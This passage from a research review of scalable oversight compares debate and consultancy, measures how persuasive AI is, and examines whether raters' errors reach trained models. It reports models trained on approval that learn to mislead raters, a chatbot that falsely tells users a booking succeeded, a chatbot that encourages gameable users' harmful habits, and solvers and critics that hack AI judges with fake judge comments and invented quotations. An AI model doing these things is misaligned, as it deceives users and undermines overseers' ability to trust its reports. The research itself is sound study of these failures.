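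In consultancy, a more persuasive consultant makes the judge less accurate if the added skill helps wrong answers more than right ones. In a hypothetical example, a weak consultant argues for right and wrong answers equally often, and convinces the judge 90% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then the average of 90% and 70%, or 80%. A stronger consultant convinces the judge 95% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, which lowers accuracy to 72.5%. A consultant that always convinced the judge would lower it to 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for correct answers after RLHF, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their arguments for wrong ones.

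The evidence from human judges points the same way but is more limited. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 80% of the time with GPT-4 as consultant and 74% of the time with skilled people, a gap that could easily arise by chance with so few sessions. When the consultant was defending a wrong answer, judges rejected GPT-4's answer 87% of the time but people's only 60% of the time. GPT-4 was apparently bad at deceiving judges in 2023, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be honest and helpful.

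Judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants argued for, which is a high error rate for a training signal. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have accepted about 88% of the right answers to reach their overall accuracy of 74%. If judges accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 85% of the time, and would do better to accept everything. They might trust the AI more if they knew how good it was, but then they would catch even fewer of its errors.

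Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found no apparent relationship between a consultant's skill and the accuracy of an AI judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. None of the published comparisons covered here tests several consultants of increasing skill on the same human judges, so how much a consultant's skill affects human accuracy remains unknown.

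### Why hidden texts and verified quotations favour debate

Suppose a judge who has not read a story has to say why its captain abandoned ship. One debater quotes the captain complaining about the crew, and the other quotes a later line in which the captain admits that the reactor is failing. The judge sees both passages, and the software guarantees that they come from the story. In consultancy, an AI defending the wrong answer would never show the line about the reactor, and the judge would not know to ask for it. Michael and colleagues found this failure in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong.

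The set-up therefore helps debate in two ways. The judge has something to learn because they haven't read the story, and verified quotations limit what a dishonest debater can claim. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is correct.

Much of the benefit of debate may come from seeing evidence for both sides and not from the argument between them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this with an AI judge. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read a case for each answer and neither side had seen the other's, compared with 77% for debate. Either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judge made little use of them. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people likewise did better on the questions the model had got wrong if they had read an argument for each answer.

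Results are weaker when debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate in this setting did not consistently beat having an AI judge answer the question directly. Some real tasks resemble the reading experiments, such as when a lawyer's assistant can quote a contract or a coding assistant can run a test. But verified quotations are less useful for judging whether a study was well designed or a plan will work, because both sides can quote accurately and still disagree about what the quotations imply.

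### Judges who already have an opinion

The reading experiments reveal little about confirmation bias, because people have no strong feelings about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared judges with mainstream and sceptical views. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. All five kinds of judge in the study, one human and four AI, were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

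The 70.1% includes whatever people already knew about two much-discussed subjects. Rahman and colleagues also gave some AI judges human-like profiles, and the best of these were right 78.5% of the time. Their higher accuracy makes them a poor substitute for real people when the aim is to measure human mistakes.

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten less familiar areas of science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were 507 people from Prolific across five experiments, although the paper's results tables include only 493 people. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up.

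Participants first said which general claim they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. Each person then chose between two more specific statements on the same subject, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. This let the researchers count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

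| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report. People were much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one after a debate, but after a consultancy they abandoned both at about the same rate, as one would expect if they accepted whichever answer the consultant argued for. Consultancy also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did, without making them more accurate.

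The rise after debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests), but 57.6% is a poor result when guessing between two answers would give 50%. With 92 people, the plausible range is about 47% to 68%, so this group alone doesn't establish that judges do better than guessing after a debate.

The gain also looks larger because this group started at only 41.3%. The other groups started at about 50% on questions from the same pool, so the low start was probably due to chance. Participants in two further experiments read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. If their answers from before the discussion are included, there are 324 people, and their accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That gain of ten points is probably a better estimate than 16, and with this many people the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

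Two differences could explain why Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88% accuracy. Those judges had passed a selection process and practised for weeks, while Carro and colleagues' participants each judged a single debate. Carro and colleagues' debaters also had no way to prove what they said. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one AI cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could not check either claim. Khan and colleagues expected debaters to invent stories like this without verified quotations.

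The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. They asked 89 people about one statement, showed them a debate about it, and then asked about a different statement on the same general subject. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The corrected p-value for whether 58.4% beats chance is 1.0, but the correction multiplies p-values and caps them at 1, so this doesn't mean there was no effect. The uncorrected value would be roughly 0.14, which is still weak evidence.

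Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit transferred because the 58.4% on the later question is nearly the same as the 57.6% among people who answered about the statement under debate. Transfer is a reasonable guess, but the experiment was too small to test it. The difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The two questions may also have differed in difficulty, and nobody answered the later one without first reading a debate.

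People's prior beliefs still affected their answers after the debate. Debate raised accuracy from 62% to 70% among people with a true general belief and from 20% to 44% among those with a false one, so most of the second group still chose the wrong answer.

Training favors the right answer only if raters choose it more than half the time. If raters who share the false belief supplied all the labels, debate would reduce the damage from training, but the reward model would still score the wrong answer higher. With β at 5, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the right one about 25% of the time after training with debate. Without debate, when raters were right 20% of the time, the model would almost never give the right answer. The researchers wrote the statements without having outside experts check them, which adds some uncertainty to all these figures.

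### Voting and discussion among human judges

Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy from weighted voting, in which three judges vote and each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Because the groups voted both times, the rise of nearly 20 points mainly measures the effect of the debate. Voting itself added about 6 points, since individual judges were right around 59% of the time after a debate.

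That difference of about six points is uncertain. The three judges in a group never voted together; the researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Ordinary majority voting gave 62.5%, so weighting by confidence changed the overall result by only two groups. A majority of three independent judges, each right 59% of the time, would be right about 63% of the time, so the ordinary voting result is about what averaging out individual errors would produce. It is not evidence that juries overcome errors their members share. When most of a group held the false general belief, the weighted vote after the debate was right only 44% of the time.

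Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy in two experiments. In one, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other, each of 105 people joined a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference well within the range of chance. A developer who wants several opinions on a debate would probably do better to collect them separately, which is also cheaper.

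People's confidence still helped to identify which verdicts were more likely to be right, as Khan and colleagues had found. After reading a debate, people who were at least 85% confident were right three quarters of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

### How persuasive current AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion on a much larger scale, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told which they were chatting with. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

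| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in these groups was reliably better than the AI.

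The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it provides. It averaged 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. Across conditions, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views. But the restriction also changed speed and length, so the experiment doesn't isolate claims as the cause.

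In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

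### Persuading someone is different from misleading a judge

The policy proposals had no correct answer, so a shift of 13 points may reflect good reasons, bad ones or a mixture. Nobody asked the participants which claims were accurate or paid them for being right, and no opponent replied to the AI. In a debate, by contrast, the judge knows that one side is defending a wrong answer, and both sides can write equally fast.

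Persuasive AI could make judges more accurate if it argues better for true answers than for false ones. This happened in Khan and colleagues' debates with AI judges, where stronger debaters gained more from being assigned the correct answer. Persuasive skill misleads a judge only when it works at least as well for false answers as for true ones, so a study needs both false answers and an answer key to detect the problem.

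Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims with an automated system and compared the results with participants' ratings. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship to whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. A rater who reacted like this would reward an AI for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

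That finding is most worrying for ordinary feedback and consultancy, where a single AI supplies all the claims. In debate, an opponent can challenge a false claim, though the judge still has to believe the challenge. Raters might also be more careful than people chatting about politics. Carro and colleagues' consultancy experiment is more relevant because its judges were looking for a correct answer. Of the 41 judges who started with a correct answer, 18 gave it up.

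The debate experiments also capped argument length, at 150 words per debater per turn in Khan and colleagues' study and 100 in Carro and colleagues'. Their judges therefore never faced the long, rapid messages that gave AI its lead over expert persuaders. A cap is easy to apply in training too. It may keep judges from being overwhelmed by claims, but on a complicated question it could leave an honest debater too little room to explain what is wrong with the opposing argument.

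## Training experiments: do raters' errors end up in the model?

A biased judgement affects alignment only if the model learns the bias in training, which doesn't always happen. The bias may be too rare in the data for the reward model to learn, or another part of the reward may outweigh it. Most of the experiments described so far measure only the judgements. To test whether the bias ends up in the model, researchers have to train a model on flawed judgements and check its answers against ground truth. Testing whether the trained model fools people also requires new raters, and few studies have done all of this.

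### A model that became more convincing but not more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closest. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long texts from the QuALITY collection and another to write Python programs. For each reading question, the first model chose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. This resembles open consultancy, except that the rater could not ask the model questions.

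The researchers trained on three different rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading questions. One model learned from the human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected in their debate experiments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the third reward was given for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. It correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

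New raters then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had the text and three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. None of the raters had an AI assistant, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
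|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The increases in false approvals that the paper's abstract gives as 24.1% and 18.3% are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs than before. In the first row, they ended up wrong more than half the time.

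Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result is not due to a few gullible raters. Raters also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Training changed the outputs in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant passages. Afterwards they were consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

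As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less. This supports the view that flaws in the reward caused the problem, but the control also differed in another way. On the reading questions, its reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not favor convincing arguments, and raters often answered that they were unsure.

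### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this effect may come from faults in the training set-up. They reran the original paper's code for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and reproduced the simulated part of the result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They also found that the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

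Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but the training code cut them off after about 480. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each shortened text still contained enough information to settle the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. GPT-4o answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full texts, so it was a reasonable though imperfect judge.

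The reward model had even less information. It saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions this. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the text, but it also omits the text from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out that the two models saw different things.

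Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version, in which both models saw the whole text. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions, telling it to distrust quotations that do not match the text. This time, accuracy rose from about 50% to above 70% during training, and the reward rose with it.

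This result does not show which change mattered most. One further run kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened texts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text clearly made a large difference to what the model could learn. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the same information was missing. This is hard to reconcile with the post's statement that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking. The model might also have learned to argue more persuasively while its accuracy stayed near chance, which only human raters could reveal.

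Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, retrain on the programming task, or retrain with the other reading reward model, which had the same blind spot. They had a small academic budget, and a single corrected run on the reading task took about three days on eight high-end processors. They found that the code for the programming task truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would be "somewhat surprised" if these issues explained most of the programming result.

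Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wanted to simulate raters who cannot read a long article for every answer they check, and compared this to earlier debate experiments in which the judge could not see the story. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended because they neither prompted the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception directly, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford long ones.

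The comparison with earlier debate experiments is weak, as Chandna and colleagues point out, because those judges had verified quotations and often an opposing debater. The comparison with hurried raters is better but exaggerates their weakness. Someone reading at normal speed could cover about a fifth of an average text in three minutes. Wen and colleagues' raters rejected more than half of the untrained model's wrong answers, partly by looking for its quotations in the text, which the reward model could not do. The corrected run instead overstates how much raters take in, because its reward model was given every text in full, and few paid raters would read that much.

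The reading experiment is therefore still good evidence that arguments trained to satisfy a supervisor who can't check them will also persuade people with a limited ability to check them, but it is poor evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary RLHF. The programming result has drawn fewer objections, but it comes from ten students and from a reward that the researchers wrote by hand rather than one learned from ratings. The two versions of the reading experiment also fit the worked example of optimisation, where the same training improves or barely improves a model depending on whether supervisors can tell persuasive wrong answers from right ones.

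### Training on simulated users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can teach a model to manipulate people. Carroll had earlier helped show this in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They retrained the chatbot after each batch of conversations and used the new version for the next batch.

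The conversations covered four situations. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. Over a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. This situation resembles the hidden error message in Lang and colleagues' theory.

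In another scenario, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage the habits. The researchers then made only some users gameable, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, while the rest preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while giving the others suitable advice.

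Such a small minority can have this effect if the model can recognise its members. In a hypothetical example, gameable users approve encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 30%, while everyone else approves encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 80%. A model that treats everyone alike gets 12% approval for encouragement and 79% for honest advice, so it learns to give honest advice. If the model can tell the groups apart, it learns a separate answer for each group, and the size of the minority matters much less.

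The simulation made such users easy to recognise, because another model had written each user's background with instructions to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users may give fewer clues. A paid rater usually gives none, because the model has no information about who will judge its answer. But the subject of a question can be a clue. If raters check arithmetic carefully but accept claims about case law with little checking, a model could learn to be careful with arithmetic and to bluff about case law.

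The usual safeguards performed poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. These tests use ordinary prompts, which may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

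Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to varying only how people respond. But Williams and colleagues had to specify the responses themselves. They consider their simulated feedback plausible for some minorities of users and acknowledge that one of the four situations is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn this kind of error in training once the feedback contains it. It is cleaner evidence of this than OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which changed several things at once, but it cannot show how many real people would reward such answers.

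### Whether a critic improves the reward

If raters' errors can reach the model, an AI assistant might help by removing them from the reward. Researchers now mostly test this with AI judges, because a training run needs far more judgements than people can supply. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judgements with a language model's. Researchers choose a judge weaker than the model they are training, to try to imitate people supervising an AI that knows more than they do.

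*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the reward without training any models. A strong model solved a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In one version, the strong model defended its solution alone. In the other, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. Neither copy was assigned a position to argue. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't score well by approving everything.

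| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs, although the first gain was only 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In those pairs, the false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. With fewer false approvals, training rewards persuasive wrong answers less often. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

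In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it was given criticism, which it treated as testimony to summarise. Whether the judge checks the critic's claims is similar to the question of how people respond to help, but the judge checked less in the same two pairs where the critic was no better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of the critic's ability.

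A later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the pattern as a threshold in the judge's ability. This resembles Irving and Askell's threshold model, with two differences. Skill at solving the problems does not define the threshold, since the judge that gained 14 points on the logic puzzles could solve only 13% of them. And below the threshold debate failed to help, whereas Irving and Askell feared it would amplify errors. An experiment without training can't rule that out, because the debaters have no chance to learn a judge's weaknesses.

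### What debaters learn when the judge's verdict is the reward

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that an AI judge was right 4 percentage points more often after models were trained to win debates. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the study did not test whether debate teaches a model to give correct answers of its own.

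The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this on hard mathematics problems with known answers. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which attacked it. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Neither reward depended on the true answer, which the team used only for measurement. The comparison runs had no critic.

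Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, these fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

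Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly. The critic's gain of about two points is small and comes from a handful of runs, and the team acknowledges that its statistical method overstates the certainty. It matters more that accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

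The team measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the correct and incorrect solutions the judge approved, and TN and FN are the incorrect and correct ones it rejected. This figure fell steadily during training without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one.

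The benefit depended on keeping the critic's responses short. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The team believes that without some such restriction, debate training will by default teach models to exploit flaws in the judge.

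The judge's rewards shaped the models' behavior more than their instructions did. The team told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it only for opposition. Over training, the critic went from conceding often to conceding rarely, and it picked at ambiguities in the wording of problems. When the team instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak.

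Some simpler remedies failed. In a preliminary test, the team had the judge pick the better of two solutions shown side by side, as raters usually do in RLHF. The solver exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Requiring solutions in numbered steps also made things worse.

### When the judge resists or believes the critic too readily

Two further tests in the same study examined how a judge responds to help. The team froze the solver and trained the critic with rewards based on the true answers, which the critic never saw. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. So the model could learn to recognise errors but struggled to convince the judge of them. The team suggests that the judge was too stubborn or its verdicts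 too noisy. Stubbornness would be a form of under-reliance, which limits how much any assistant can contribute to the reward.

The other test made the judge weaker by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge erred in the opposite direction and was easily swayed. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. The solver's replies were not especially honest either, and they also used capital letters and accusations.

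Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with different models. According to the Google DeepMind study, the solver in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticism and the judge got worse. The Google DeepMind team thinks the results may have differed because of the problems used. Those Wells and colleagues used were so easy that the solver and judge already handled most of them at the start, which left little to gain from honest criticism.

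A solver can improve while its judge deteriorates because training depends on the gap between the scores of correct and wrong solutions. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge approves 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its MCC drops from 0.44 to 0.25, and it now rejects most correct solutions. But correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones, so the solver learns to produce correct ones, though more slowly. If the critic's bluffs worked even better against correct solutions, the gap could reverse.

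The two kinds of judge hacking therefore do different harm. When a solver hacks the judge, wrong answers are approved and directly rewarded, whereas a critic that hacks the judge gets right answers rejected, which weakens the reward for them. The critic also learns to make false accusations, which would be a further problem if a developer used its comments for something else, such as advising human reviewers.

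### What AI judges can reveal about human ones

AI judges make these experiments affordable, but they share only some of people's weaknesses. A comment that impersonates the judge would probably not fool a person, because people know what they have decided. People get tired, hold opinions about politics and diet, and dislike admitting that they were wrong. They may also learn to discount a bluff after seeing it twenty times, whereas a frozen model will be fooled every time.

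That last difference is smaller than it seems, because the reward model in RLHF is also frozen between updates and can have flaws that no rater has. RLAIF experiments are therefore a fairly good guide to how a model exploits a fixed, imperfect scorer, but they are less useful for predicting which exploits would also work on people. Those exploits are the dangerous ones, because developers who read the outputs would miss them too.

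When the Google DeepMind team trained a model on a fifth of the data, its ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. The team's explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. The finding probably applies to both kinds of judge. If human weaknesses also recur across subjects, a model could learn to exploit them from relatively few badly judged examples.

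Researchers can check a stand-in for human raters against people, as Wen and colleagues did when they compared their two-test reward with students' verdicts. But even if the two agree closely on ordinary answers, they may disagree on answers that a model has learned to produce because they exploit the stand-in. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the students shared the stand-in's weakness, and their approval rose along with the reward. None of the 2026 experiments on debate checked whether human raters' approval rose in the same way. They also used problems with definite answers, and the Google DeepMind team warns that judges may find persuasive nonsense much harder to recognise when a problem has no definite answer.

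Developers may also use AI judges in real training. The Google DeepMind team considers it natural for one generation of models to judge the next. If so, an experiment with a weaker AI judge tests the method directly, rather than using the AI to stand in for a person. Human errors would still matter, but they would enter earlier, through the judgements people make when they train the AI judge and decide that it is good enough.

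## Why simple tasks can hide the problem, and what capability changes

Most experiments so far have used short questions with known answers, and the models were wrong often enough that people had mistakes to find. People may supervise an AI well under those conditions but badly when answers are harder to check or the AI knows more than they do.

### An early success and a simpler explanation

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers score the results against expert answers.

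People did two tasks, each with four possible answers per question. One used exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. The other used questions about QuALITY stories, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and people had five minutes per question. In both tasks, they could chat with one of Anthropic's language models but not search the web.

| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
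|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores by a wide margin. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person outscored the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which would not be possible in real supervision. Confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, and the group's most confident joint answers were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues did not claim that chatting with a model would be enough to supervise more capable ones.

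Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A second dataset from the same team showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. This pattern fits Recchia and colleagues' suspicion that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If people had caught the model's errors mainly by questioning it, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers.

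The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people would talk longer about hard questions even if talking helped. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could explain the whole exam result. If people guess among four options whenever they don't know the answer, they must know about 43 of 100 answers to score 57%. If they instead copy the model on the other 57 questions, and it gets 57% of those right, they gain about 33 more correct answers. Their total would be about 76%, close to the actual score of 75%.

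On the stories, the same calculation gives 72, while the actual figure was 77. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants said they had asked the model for quotations and searched the text for names it mentioned, such as "radium gun". They could check the model's claims this way because they had the story in front of them.

### When the model knows everything the rater knows

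A rater who answers the questions they know and defers to the AI on the rest does better than the AI only on questions where the rater knows something the AI does not. In an invented example, a rater knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions.

| AI model | Right on the 40 the rater knows | Right on the other 60 | AI alone | Rater with AI | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 26 | 39 | 65% | 79% | 14 of 35 |
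| Stronger | 38 | 45 | 83% | 85% | 2 of 17 |
| Knows all that the rater knows | 40 | 48 | 88% | 88% | 0 of 12 |

As the model improves, the rater goes from correcting 40% of the AI's errors to correcting none, a false approval rate of 100%. But the rater's accuracy rises from 79% to 88%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would think supervision was getting better.

Recchia and colleagues' experiments came close to the last row, and the errors people still caught were often ones where the model contradicted itself. Raters with no knowledge advantage need a method that still works as models become more consistent.

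### Who is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

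| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

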